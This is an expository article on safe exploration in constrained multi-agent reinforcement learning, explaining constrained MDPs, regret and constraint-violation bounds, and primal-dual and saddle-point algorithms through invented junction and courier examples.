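# Safe Exploration in Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Regret and Constraint-Violation Guarantees

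## What does safe learning mean when several agents share a limit?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some trials do damage, and safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent gather the experience it needs while keeping that damage under a stated limit. This is harder when several agents learn at the same time and share one limit, as with robots in a warehouse aisle, transmitters on one radio band or cars at a junction. Fairly recent theory gives mathematical guarantees for this case, usually an upper bound on the reward the agents lose while they learn and another on how far they exceed the limit. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe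 to be the first such pair of bounds for agents that compete under a joint constraint.

Picture two self-driving cars, car 1 and car 2, that arrive together at a junction with no lights. The encounter lasts two time steps. In each step a car that is still at the line either holds or goes. Going in the first step earns that car 1 point, going in the second earns half a point, and a car that never goes earns nothing. If both cars go in the same step, they collide. The road authority tolerates an average of 0.02 collisions per encounter, or one in fifty. (The figures are invented, and the physics is kind: a collision goes on the record and both cars then drive on.)

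A car's *state* is its situation at a given step, here waiting or cleared. Its *action* is to hold or to go. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. One encounter is an *episode*, and its number of steps, here two, is the *horizon*. After each episode the cars return to the line, adjust their policies based on what happened, and meet again, perhaps many thousands of times.

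### One agent and one limit

Take car 2 away for a moment and let the danger come from cyclists. Going in the first step, before the view has cleared, brings an expected 0.04 collisions with a cyclist. Going in the second brings 0.01. Car 1 now faces a *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP. Its ingredients are the states, the actions, the horizon, the transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action), a reward function r, a separate cost function c and a threshold b. If R(π) and C(π) stand for the expected total reward and cost of one episode under policy π, the task is to

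maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints of this kind as the main formalism for safe exploration. They argue that if a single reward includes a penalty for hazards instead, a designer cannot check in advance which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces a dangerous agent, while too large a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything. With a constraint, people can choose the threshold directly, for example 0.02.

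Here, "safe" means only that the expected cost stays within the specified limit, so a cap of 0.02 expected collisions still permits collisions. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) contrast this kind of limit with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step, such as a torque that a robot arm may never exceed. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained MDPs meet the limit only once they have converged and may break it before then. To respect the limit in every episode, including the first, a learner needs some prior knowledge of its environment, because without any, nobody can certify a policy as safe.

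The theory also assumes that the cost function captures the harm. If the authority counts dented cars but not near misses with pedestrians, every guarantee still holds, but only for dented cars. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that people can teach an agent its costs through human feedback, as they can with rewards, and that a prohibition like "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from task to task better than a reward does.

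Learning the costs introduces its own errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) examines the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning human comparisons into scores. The model tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs, but real costs often have a long tail because one collision tends to lead to others. The learned average is then too low, and a policy can appear to stay within a limit that it actually breaks. A bound on violation doesn't protect against this because it is based on the same learned costs.

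### Occupancy measures

Policies are awkward to optimise directly, and much of the theory works instead with a tally of where a policy leads. The *occupancy measure* q gives, for each step, the probability that the agent is in a particular state and takes a particular action there. Let the lone car 1 go with probability 0.5 in the first step and, if it is still waiting, with probability 0.4 in the second. At step one, q(waiting, go) and q(waiting, hold) are both 0.5. At step two the car has already cleared with probability 0.5, while q(waiting, go) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and q(waiting, hold) = 0.3. Then:

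Expected reward = 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

Expected cost = 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.022

Both are linear in q because each is a weighted sum of q's entries, with the rewards or costs as fixed weights. In terms of the policy's probabilities, p₁ and p₂, the same reward is p₁ + 0.5(1 − p₁)p₂, which is not linear because it contains a product of the two unknowns. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives a three-line proof of the general case. The expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs at each step, and each step's expected cost is the sum, over all states and actions, of the cost of taking that action in that state times the probability of doing so at that step.

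In a valid occupancy measure, the entries for each step must sum to one, and the probability entering a state must equal the probability leaving it. For example, 0.2 + 0.3 at step two matches the 0.5 at step one. These conditions are also linear, so the constrained MDP becomes a linear program, which standard software solves well at moderate size. We can then recover the policy from q by division (0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4).

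The policy above overshoots the cap by 0.002. The best policy within the cap goes at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise goes in the second step, for a reward of 2/3 and a cost of exactly 0.02. No fixed choice does as well, since always going at once exceeds the cap and always waiting for the second step earns only 0.5. Efroni and colleagues stress that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise.

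### Two agents and a coupled constraint

This section brings car 2 back into the example and leaves out the cyclists. A *constrained Markov game* extends the constrained MDP to several agents, whose rewards, costs or transitions may depend on what the others do. The general model goes back to Altman and Shwartz (2000). Jaśkiewicz and Nowak credit them with the first study of constrained stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, though Shimkin had treated a zero-sum case in 1994. According to *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, by Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, the 2000 work established that an equilibrium exists when all players jointly control one process and can all see its state. The players in that early theory knew the transition probabilities from the start, so they did no exploring.

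A limit on car 1's hard braking is an individual constraint if car 2 has no influence on that braking. A limit on collisions between the cars is a *coupled constraint*, because its value depends on the behaviour of more than one agent. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a junction, where telling whether a set of actions causes a collision requires knowing everyone's actions. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) distinguishes shared from non-shared coupled constraints. A shared constraint applies equally to all players, as the authority's cap does. With non-shared constraints, each player has its own limit, which other players' conduct can still cause it to exceed.

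Suppose that car 1 keeps the policy worked out above, that car 2 goes in the first step with probability 0.4 and in the second with probability 0.3, and that the cars randomise independently. The expected number of collisions is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, thirteen times the cap. This total is linear in either car's probabilities when the other's are fixed, and *bilinear* when both vary, so halving every probability of going cuts the expected collisions to a quarter. Rewards that depend on both agents are also bilinear. For example, if car 2 scores a point whenever it goes while car 1 holds, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.29.

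Because of bilinearity, averaging safe policies can produce unsafe ones. For example, two cars don't collide if car 1 goes immediately and car 2 stays put, or if they swap roles. But if each car averages its own two policies, so that each independently goes immediately half the time, they collide in a quarter of encounters.

Ding and colleagues avoid this trouble in the constraint while keeping it in the reward. Their game is zero-sum: a single bilinear reward, which one player tries to make small and the other large. Each player moves through its own states, unaffected by the other's moves. Their constraint has the form

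⟨q₁, g⟩ + ⟨q₂, h⟩ ≤ b,

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum used above and g and h each depend on one player only. (They call g and h utilities, though with an upper limit they work as costs.) This suits a budget from which two agents draw. It suits collisions rather badly, since the sum is the same whether two cars go together or one after the other. To bring the junction under it, the authority would have to cap some stand-in, such as the total number of blind entries. The cost functions of Alatur and colleagues take the joint action as input and can count real collisions.

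Since the cars have different objectives, an equilibrium replaces the "best policy" of the one-agent problem. A *constrained Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies that meets the limit and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy without breaking the limit. Suppose each car at the junction again earns points for its own crossing. In one equilibrium, car 1 always goes at once, while car 2 goes at once with probability 0.02 and otherwise in the second step. They earn 1 and 0.51 points. Car 2 would gain by going early more often, but any increase would break the limit. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium.

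There is also a much worse equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability about 0.126 in the first step and 0.063 in the second, and otherwise waits. Each earns about 0.16. This is stable because neither car can do better within the cap, given the other's policy. In all three cases, the cars use the full collision allowance. Whether equilibria exist in general, and whether anyone can compute them, depends heavily on the type of game.

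### Regret and cumulative violation

A learner that starts in ignorance will make mistakes, and the two standard measures count them over all T episodes. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, set this approach against work that judges only the policy the agent ends up with. For one agent, let π⋆ be the best policy that meets the limit and πₜ the policy that the agent uses in episode t. In the reward form that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses, *regret* is the reward lost relative to π⋆:

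Regret(T) = Σₜ [R(π⋆) − R(πₜ)]

*Cumulative violation* is the positive part of the summed excess over the threshold:

Violation(T) = [Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b)]₊

where [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

A useful guarantee has to bound both regret and constraint violation, because a policy can do well on one and badly on the other. In the earlier example of car 1 among the cyclists, if the car always waits for the second step, it never breaks the cap, but it loses 1/6 of a point per episode, or about 1,667 points over 10,000 episodes. If it always goes at once, it earns more than the best policy that respects the cap, so its regret is negative, but after 10,000 episodes the expected number of collisions is 200 above the allowance.

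The violation formula applies its bracket after summing over episodes, so an episode with an expected cost of 0.04 and one with a cost of zero cancel out. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". Strong violation, a stricter measure, adds up each episode's excess with no offsetting.

In a game, the benchmark is an equilibrium. Ding and colleagues take a pair (q₁⋆, q₂⋆) that is an equilibrium in hindsight, for the sum of the rewards rᵗ over all episodes, and define

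Regret(T) = Σₜ (⟨q₁ᵗ · q₂⋆, rᵗ⟩ − ⟨q₁⋆ · q₂ᵗ, rᵗ⟩)

The part with q₁ᵗ is the reward that the minimising player, using its actual policy, would concede to an equilibrium opponent. The part with q₂ᵗ is the reward that the maximising player, using its actual policy, would win from an equilibrium opponent. If both play their equilibrium policies, the two parts are equal and the regret is zero. Ding and colleagues call this a weak notion of regret and chose it because a version closer to the one-agent definition is statistically and computationally hard to control. For the violation, they replace C(πₜ) with ⟨q₁ᵗ, gᵗ⟩ + ⟨q₂ᵗ, hᵗ⟩, where gᵗ and hᵗ are the costs realised in episode t.

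Most bounds in this field grow like the square root of T. With a multiplying factor of one, that means:

| Episodes T | Total, √T | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The average violation shrinks towards zero while the total keeps growing. At the junction, a violation of this size would allow an average of 0.12 expected collisions per encounter over the first 100 encounters, 0.03 over 10,000 and 0.021 over a million, by which time the cars would have caused up to 1,000 more collisions than the authority allowed. Reducing the average violation tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes. Real bounds are looser than those in the table because the factor in front of √T grows with the size of the problem. For one agent without constraints, the bound of Jaksch and colleagues starts with the constant 34, which is then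 multiplied by the number of states and other quantities. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on square-root growth across all problems of a given size, so the slow decline in the average is partly inherent in learning.

### Optimism, a price and some slack

An agent that always acts on its current best guess may never discover that the guess is wrong. Jaksch and colleagues address this with *optimism*. The agent keeps a confidence set of all the models of the environment that the data have not ruled out at a chosen probability. It picks the most favourable model in the set and follows a policy that is best, or nearly so, for that model. The agent collects a high reward if the model is accurate; otherwise it ends up in situations where the model is wrong, and the new data shrink the set. Under a constraint, the agent can also be optimistic about costs, but this is riskier because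 a car that has rarely gone in the first step may plan as though doing so were nearly harmless.

The *dual variable*, or Lagrange multiplier, λ turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises r − λc in place of r, and λ moves with the excess:

λ ← λ + α(C(π) − b), but never below zero,

where α is a step size. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. With α = 5, the two cars that averaged 0.26 collisions would see the price rise by 5 × 0.24 = 1.2, which is more than either can earn by crossing. Once they fall below the cap, the price comes down again. An algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ is a *primal-dual method*.

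Such methods usually need the *Slater condition*, which requires that some policy meet the constraint with room to spare. Ding and colleagues require a pair (q̄₁, q̄₂) and a margin ξ > 0 such that ⟨q̄₁, g⟩ + ⟨q̄₂, h⟩ + ξ ≤ b. In the junction example, two cars that never move cause no collisions and leave a margin of 0.02. Without any margin, the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the limit could grow without bound.

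Altman and colleagues use a stricter version, in which every player has a policy that satisfies its own constraints with a margin *whatever the others do*. Two cars meet this condition because, in the model, nobody can hit a car that stays at the line. Three cars under one cap on all collisions don't meet it, because cars 2 and 3 can still hit each other when car 1 stays at the line.

### What a second learner adds

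Ding and colleagues give two reasons why the one-agent results do not carry over to their game. The joint optimisation is not convex, which is the averaging problem from the junction example, and each agent's environment changes as the others learn. For example, car 1 may have learned from a thousand episodes that going at once ends in a collision four times in ten. If car 2 then learns to go at once nine times in ten, the risk more than doubles and car 1's estimate is out of date, even though the road, car 1's observed state and its action have not changed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), adds that this effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's policies.

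This can invalidate a constrained learner's guarantee. Ding and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and co-authors showing that when the constraint changes adversarially between episodes, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T, even against a fixed opponent. They therefore let the rewards change arbitrarily but require the costs to vary randomly around fixed averages. But if all the other players keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary constrained MDP, as Altman and colleagues observe, and single-agent methods apply again.

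The other difficulty is responsibility for the limit. Under a coupled constraint, any one agent can cause a violation that counts against all of them, and Jordan and Kamgarpour note that violations by some players may leave the rest with no feasible response. This can happen even when no agent is reckless. Suppose that both cars have so far held back in the first step. Each correctly works out that going at once would be perfectly safe given what the other has done so far. If both switch in the same episode, they are certain to collide, although either change would have been safe by itself. Alatur and colleagues conclude that algorithms in which every agent independently improves its own objective are hard to use here, because the agents may need to coordinate to satisfy the constraints, at least while they are learning.

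## How does a single agent explore under a constraint?

Algorithms for constrained games take most of their components from a simpler problem, in which one agent learns alone and the transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. The agent must estimate how the environment behaves and how wrong that estimate might be. It must then choose a policy that earns high reward and, as far as it can tell from the estimate, satisfies the constraint.

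### From visit counts to a confidence set

Return to car 1 among the cyclists, but put ice on the road. A car that goes now sometimes slides back to the line, and it earns its points only by getting across. The car doesn't know how often it will slide, so it has to count. Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and M(s, a, s′) the number of those times that led to state s′. The estimated transition probability is the ratio

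P̂(s′ | s, a) = M(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

A car that has crossed on 9 attempts out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.9, and so does one that has crossed on 900 out of 1,000. The difference shows up in the error radius:

ε(s, a) = √( 2n log[(T + 1)SA/ζ] / N(s, a) )

Here n is the number of possible next states, S and A are the total numbers of states and actions, T is the number of episodes, and ζ is the allowed probability that the confidence set excludes the true transition model. The set contains every transition model whose probabilities for (s, a) differ from P̂ by a total of at most ε across all next states.

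For the icy junction, take T = 10,000 and ζ = 0.05. There are two actions and two possible next states (waiting and cleared). The total number of states is four, because this method counts the states of each step separately and adds one for the end of the episode. The logarithm is then about 14.3. After 10 visits the radius is √(57.1/10) = 2.39. Two probability distributions differ by at most 2 in this measure, so the set still contains every possible model, including one in which the car never gets across. A hundred times as many visits makes the radius ten times smaller, so after 1,000 visits it is 0.239. The chances of crossing and of sliding back sum to 1, so each can be off by at most half the radius, and the chance of crossing lies between 0.78 and 1. The logarithm is needed for the bound to hold for all states, actions and episodes at once, whatever policies the agent has followed.

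Efroni and colleagues use a radius that also depends on how variable the outcome is. On the icy road, their radius is ±0.15 after 1,000 visits, slightly wider than the ±0.12 above, but after 10,000 visits it is narrower, at ±0.032 compared with ±0.038.

The agent revises the set only at the start of each epoch, a rule Qiu and colleagues take from Jaksch and colleagues. An epoch ends when the agent's visit count for some state-action pair has doubled since the epoch began. Doublings soon become rare, since a count that starts at one can double at most thirteen times over 10,000 episodes. Infrequent revision saves computation, but Qiu and colleagues also need it to keep the violation down to order √T. Their bound on violation includes the total distance that the agent's plan moves between episodes, and the plan can change sharply whenever the agent revises the set.

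### Planning with a linear program

When the transition probabilities are known, the best policy comes from a linear program over occupancy measures. With a confidence set, the planner has to choose a model as well as a policy. The probability of ending up in a state then contains a product of two unknowns, and the problem is no longer linear. OptCMDP, the first of four algorithms from Efroni and colleagues, gets round this with a finer tally, z(s, a, s′), the probability that the agent is in s, takes a *and lands in s′*. The confidence set then becomes a pair of linear conditions:

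(P̂ − β) Σ z(s, a, ·) ≤ z(s, a, s′) ≤ (P̂ + β) Σ z(s, a, ·),

where β is the error radius for that transition and the sum runs over all next states. If car 1 goes at once with probability 0.5 and its chance of crossing lies between 0.78 and 1, then z(waiting, go, cleared) lies between 0.39 and 0.5. An optimistic planner takes 0.5 and plans as though there were no ice. Dividing z by its sums gives back both the policy and the model that the planner has assumed.

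An optimistic algorithm must treat the best safe policy as admissible in every episode, and it must never rate a policy as worse than it is. Efroni and colleagues meet both conditions by using the lower end of the confidence interval for every cost. As long as the true model is in the confidence set, the optimization program always has a solution and every safe policy counts as safe, but some unsafe policies do too.

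For rare harms this can last a long time. On a dry road, going at once causes 0.04 collisions in expectation, and the cap is 0.02, so the planner can reject "always go at once" only when the radius for the cost is below about 0.02. With the constants of Efroni and colleagues, a run of a million episodes and a 5% chance of error, reaching that radius takes about 107,000 attempts, which would cause about 2,100 more collisions than the cap allows.

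The program is also large, with about S²AL variables for an episode of L steps. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps needs half a billion. A variant called OptCMDP-bonus uses the estimated transitions unchanged and subtracts a bonus from each cost to cover the uncertainty about both costs and transitions. It needs only SAL variables, or half a million in the same problem. But the bonus has to be big, which can push the planner's estimates of a policy's value far outside the range of possible values. Both algorithms have regret and violation of order √T, but the part of the bound that doesn't grow with T is much larger for the bonus version.

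### Putting a price on the limit

Solving even the smaller program in every episode is expensive. The other two algorithms of Efroni and colleagues replace the limit with a price, using the Lagrangian

ℒ(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

We can treat ℒ as the payoff in a game between the agent, which chooses π to maximize it, and an opponent, which chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, C(π) − b is positive, and the opponent can make ℒ as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and ℒ is just the reward. An agent that moves first should therefore choose the best policy within the limit. Strong duality, which holds for a constrained MDP with one agent, means that the game has the same value if the opponent moves first.

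The dual update uses gradient descent to minimize ℒ over λ. The derivative of ℒ with respect to λ is −(C(π) − b), so a descent step with step size α adds α(C(π) − b) to λ. Replacing any negative result with zero gives the update rule from the previous section.

The algorithm OptDual-CMDP alternates this step with full planning. In each episode, it uses optimistic estimates to find the best policy for the reward minus the cost weighted by the dual variable. This problem has no constraint, so the planner can solve it by working backwards from the last time step.

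On the dry road, going at once is worth 1 − 0.04λ to car 1, and going in the second step is worth 0.5 − 0.01λ. The two are equal at λ ≈ 16.7. When λ is lower, the car always goes at once, and the risk of 0.04 makes λ rise. When λ is higher, the car always waits for the second step, and the risk of 0.01 makes λ fall. Once λ has settled around 16.7, the car goes at once in about one episode in three, and those episodes carry twice the permitted risk. The car never adopts the best policy within the cap, which goes at once with probability 1/3 in every episode.

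The average comes out right, but only because safe episodes offset unsafe ones. For their price-based algorithms, Efroni and colleagues could bound only this net excess, whereas their linear programs come with a bound on the sum of every episode's excess. They believe that the gap comes from what is known about gradient steps on the price and not from a loose proof. (A later policy-optimisation method, in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), reaches order √T on the stricter measure.)

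The price also works as a running tally. It starts at zero and each episode adds at least α(C(πₜ) − b), so after T episodes

Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b) ≤ λ / α.

If the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded and α is of order 1/√T, the violation is of order √T. The Slater condition, which requires that some policy meet the limit with room to spare, bounds the multiplier needed to enforce the constraint. For any such policy, the bound is the reward it gives up compared with the best safe policy, divided by its margin. Always waiting for the second step gives up 1/6 of a point and has a margin of 0.01, so the bound is 16.7, which is exactly the multiplier at which the car switches. With a margin of 0.001 and the same loss of reward, the bound would be 167 and the guarantee would be correspondingly weaker.

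### Small steps with mirror descent

Jumping to the best response in each episode becomes dangerous if the rewards can change arbitrarily. An adversary who knows that the car always does what would have paid best so far can arrange for that choice to pay badly next time. *Online mirror descent* makes the agent move gradually. The new policy maximises

η × (latest reward − priced cost) − (distance from the old policy),

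where η is a step size. The usual distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two distributions q and q′ it is

D(q, q′) = Σ q log(q / q′),

which is zero if they are the same and grows steeply if q gives weight to something that q′ all but excludes. (For occupancy measures, Qiu and colleagues add a term that vanishes when the two have the same total.) With this distance, and with no conditions on the new distribution except that it sums to one, there is a simple solution. The agent multiplies each old probability by e raised to η times that action's score, then rescales.

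Suppose car 1 goes at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise goes in the second step, with λ = 10 and η = 0.5. Going at once scores 0.6 and waiting scores 0.4, so the weights are 0.5e^0.3 and 0.5e^0.2. Normalizing them raises the probability of going at once to 0.525, whereas a full best response would raise it to 1. With λ = 20, the scores would be 0.2 and 0.3, and the probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.488.

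OptPrimalDual-CMDP, the last of the four algorithms, makes this update in every state. It scores each action by the expected reward and cost over the rest of the episode, weighting the cost by a Lagrange multiplier that it caps at the Slater ratio.

| Algorithm | Main work in each episode | Violation it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program with about S²AL variables | Sum of every episode's excess |
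| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program with about SAL variables | Sum of every episode's excess |
| OptDual-CMDP | Planning without a constraint, then a price step | Net excess |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluating the current policy, then small policy and price steps | Net excess |

The method that needs the least computation per episode thus has the weakest guarantee. Efroni and colleagues studied it anyway because many algorithms used in practice rely on Lagrange multipliers.

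### The upper-confidence primal-dual algorithm

Qiu and colleagues combine the confidence set, the Lagrange multiplier and mirror descent in one algorithm. It allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but assumes that the costs vary randomly around fixed averages. It also assumes that the agent sees all the rewards and costs after each episode, including those of actions it didn't take.

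In each episode, the agent mixes the uniform distribution into its last occupancy measure with weight 1/T. Without this, a probability could shrink almost to zero, and a multiplicative update would take a very long time to raise it again. The agent then applies the exponential update, using the latest rewards and the current penalty weight on the latest costs. The result usually isn't a valid occupancy measure for any plausible model, so the agent projects it onto the nearest one that some model in the confidence set could produce. This projection is optimistic because it allows even the most favorable model in the set. The agent normalizes the projected measure at each state to get a policy, updates the penalty weight, runs the episode and adds to its counts. If a count has doubled, a new epoch begins.

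The main theorem bounds both regret and violation by order

L S √(A T),

up to logarithmic factors. The benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight that respects the average costs. No algorithm can have regret of lower order than √(LSAT), even without a constraint, so the result is within a factor of about √(LS) of the best possible. For the junction, with L = 2, S = 4 and A = 2, the expression is about 1,131 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.11 per episode, which is more than five times the cap of 0.02. It takes 320,000 episodes for the average to fall to 0.02, and this leaves out the logarithms and a constant that grows with the size of the Lagrange multipliers. For rare costs, where the multipliers are large, the guarantee says little until the run is very long.

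Qiu and colleagues assume only that the Lagrange multipliers stay bounded when the rewards are averaged over any stretch of √T episodes, which is weaker than the Slater condition. Zuo and Stradi (2026) show in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that an agent that starts out knowing a policy strictly within the limit can do better and stay within the limit in every episode.

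### Why rewards may change at will but costs may not

The impossibility result mentioned in the previous section rules out letting an adversary choose the costs as well. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved it in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, using a game with two actions and no states. We can think of the decision-maker as a driver, with an opponent who decides in each round whether the road is calm or rough.

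| | Calm road | Rough road |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The average cost must not exceed zero, but negative costs can offset positive ones. If the road is rough in no more than half of the rounds, a driver who is always bold meets the limit and gets a reward of 1 per round, which is the benchmark in hindsight.

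The opponent keeps the road rough until the driver has been bold in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. It then makes the road calm for as many rounds as the rough spell lasted, and starts again. If the driver stays above three quarters, the road stays rough forever and the average cost ends up at a half or more. Otherwise the calm spell arrives, and by its end the road has been rough exactly half the time, so constant boldness would have been allowed and would have earned 1 per round. But the calm spell began at least halfway through, and the driver was cautious in at least a quarter of the rounds before it, so the driver has earned at most 7/8 per round on average. The regret is therefore at least T/8 at the end of every cycle. During the rough spell, the driver cannot know whether calm rounds will follow to offset the cost of boldness.

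In this game, the most that any strategy can guarantee falls linearly with the fraction of time the road is rough, from 1 when it is always calm to 0 when it is always rough. If the road is rough half the time, the driver can guarantee 0.5, which is half the benchmark.

Adversarial costs could weaken the regret bound that Qiu and colleagues prove. The bound includes the sum, over all episodes, of the current Lagrange multiplier times the amount by which the benchmark policy would have exceeded the limit in that episode. If costs are random, the benchmark policy respects the limit on average whatever the multiplier is, and the sum stays small. An adversary could make the sum large by choosing costs that push the benchmark policy over the limit when the multiplier is high. An adversary that changes only the rewards can't do this, because rewards don't affect which policies are safe.

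### Constraints that change anyway

Real constraints change, for example with the weather or traffic, and several groups have found assumptions under which learning is still possible. One option is to weaken the benchmark. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) compare the agent only with policies that meet the limit in every episode, not just on average. They get regret and violation of order √T without the Slater condition, even when an adversary picks both rewards and costs. The transition probabilities must stay fixed, and the agent must see the full reward and cost functions after each episode.

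In the driver's game, this benchmark is much weaker than the old one. A policy that is safe even on rough rounds can be bold at most half the time. On a road that is rough half the time, it earns 0.25 per round, compared with 1 for the old benchmark. A single extreme episode can also weaken the benchmark. If staying at the line is the only safe choice in one blizzard, the benchmark is a car that never moves, and low regret against it means very little.

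*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) uses one algorithm for both random and adversarial costs. While the accumulated violation is no more than random costs would explain, the algorithm estimates each cost by a plain average. Beyond that point it gives recent observations more weight. With random costs, regret and violation over T episodes are of order √T, even when safe episodes are not allowed to offset unsafe ones. With adversarial costs, violation still grows more slowly than T, but the agent is guaranteed only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward it could earn without constraints. Here ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the limits at its worst state and action, in the worst episode. A margin of 0.25 guarantees a fifth of that reward, and a margin of 0.02 guarantees about 2%.

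For problems without states, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Gatti, 2026) addresses cases between these two extremes. When the agent sees all rewards and costs, it gives bounds of order √T + C on both regret and violation, where C measures how much the constraints change over the run. The bounds therefore stay close to order √T when the constraints change little.

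Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the transition probabilities change too. They measure regret against the best policy for each episode, a much more demanding benchmark than a fixed policy, but the agent must know a *variation budget*, an upper limit on how much the rewards, costs, transitions and optimal policies change in total. The algorithm periodically discards its old data and resets its policy to uniform so that it doesn't plan for conditions that no longer hold.

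The agent must also know one of two things. The first is a margin γ by which some policy meets the constraint in every episode, which lets the agent cap the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. With a finite number of states, regret and violation are then of order T^(2/3)B^(1/3)/γ, where B is the total variation. The second is how much the costs and transitions will change between restarts, which an electricity supplier might know from a demand forecast. The agent then needs no margin, but the multiplier could grow without limit, so the algorithm shrinks it slightly in each episode. Regret and violation can both be of order T^(3/4), or the agent can reduce regret to order T^(2/3) if it accepts violation of order T^(5/6).

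All these bounds are worse than √T. Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 while √T is 1,000. If the environment shifts by a fixed amount in every episode, B and the bound both grow in proportion to T, so the bound guarantees nothing. A second learner can change the first one's environment in this way, and the first learner usually has no budget that limits the change.

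## How does the saddle-point method work for two competing agents?

UCB-CSAPO (Upper Confidence Bound Constrained SAddle-Point Optimization), the algorithm of Ding and colleagues, applies to games in which each player affects the other only through the reward and through how much of a shared allowance it uses up. One player's learning therefore disrupts the other's calculations less, because most of the disturbance is in the reward, and single-agent methods already tolerate rewards that change arbitrarily.

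### The game

The constraint in these games adds up two separate costs and cannot count collisions, so take two rival courier firms, A and B, in place of the cars. An episode is a day with three steps: morning, afternoon and evening. In each step, each firm delivers by van or by cargo bike. The town allows the two firms together an average of 3 van-periods a day, out of a possible 6. The reward in each step is B's share of the parcels, which starts at 0.5 and shifts towards a firm that uses vans. (These figures are invented too.)

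| Share won by using vans | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Firm B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

B, the max-player, tries to raise the reward, and A, the min-player, tries to lower it. If both use vans in the morning, B's share is 0.5 + 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.55.

Each firm also has a state, such as whether its vans are in working order, and transition probabilities that it doesn't know at first. These are independent: driving can wear out a firm's own vans but not its rival's. During the day, each firm sees only its own state. (The sums below leave breakdowns out.) With x and a for A's state and action, and y and a′ for B's, the expected reward of one episode is

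⟨q₁ · q₂, r⟩ = Σ q₁(x, a) q₂(y, a′) r(x, y, a, a′),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. The whole problem is then to

minimise over q₁ and maximise over q₂: Σₜ ⟨q₁ · q₂, rᵗ⟩

subject to ⟨q₁, g⟩ + ⟨q₂, h⟩ ≤ b.

For the couriers, g and h are 1 for a van and 0 for a bike, and b = 3. In general, each player's cost per step lies between 0 and 1, so their total cost over L steps is at most 2L, and a b above that would never restrict them. The reward functions rᵗ may change arbitrarily from day to day, but the costs may only vary randomly around g and h because of the impossibility result for adversarial constraints.

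Because the limit is additive, the average of two pairs of plans that respect it also respects it. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that well-studied methods make a zero-sum game with this kind of shared limit tractable, and that even a simple bilinear limit loses the averaging property. If each player instead has its own limit that depends on what the other does, the problem is intractable. Some collision limits can be approximated in additive form. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) replaces collision avoidance with a linear shared constraint, but this rules out some safe movements.

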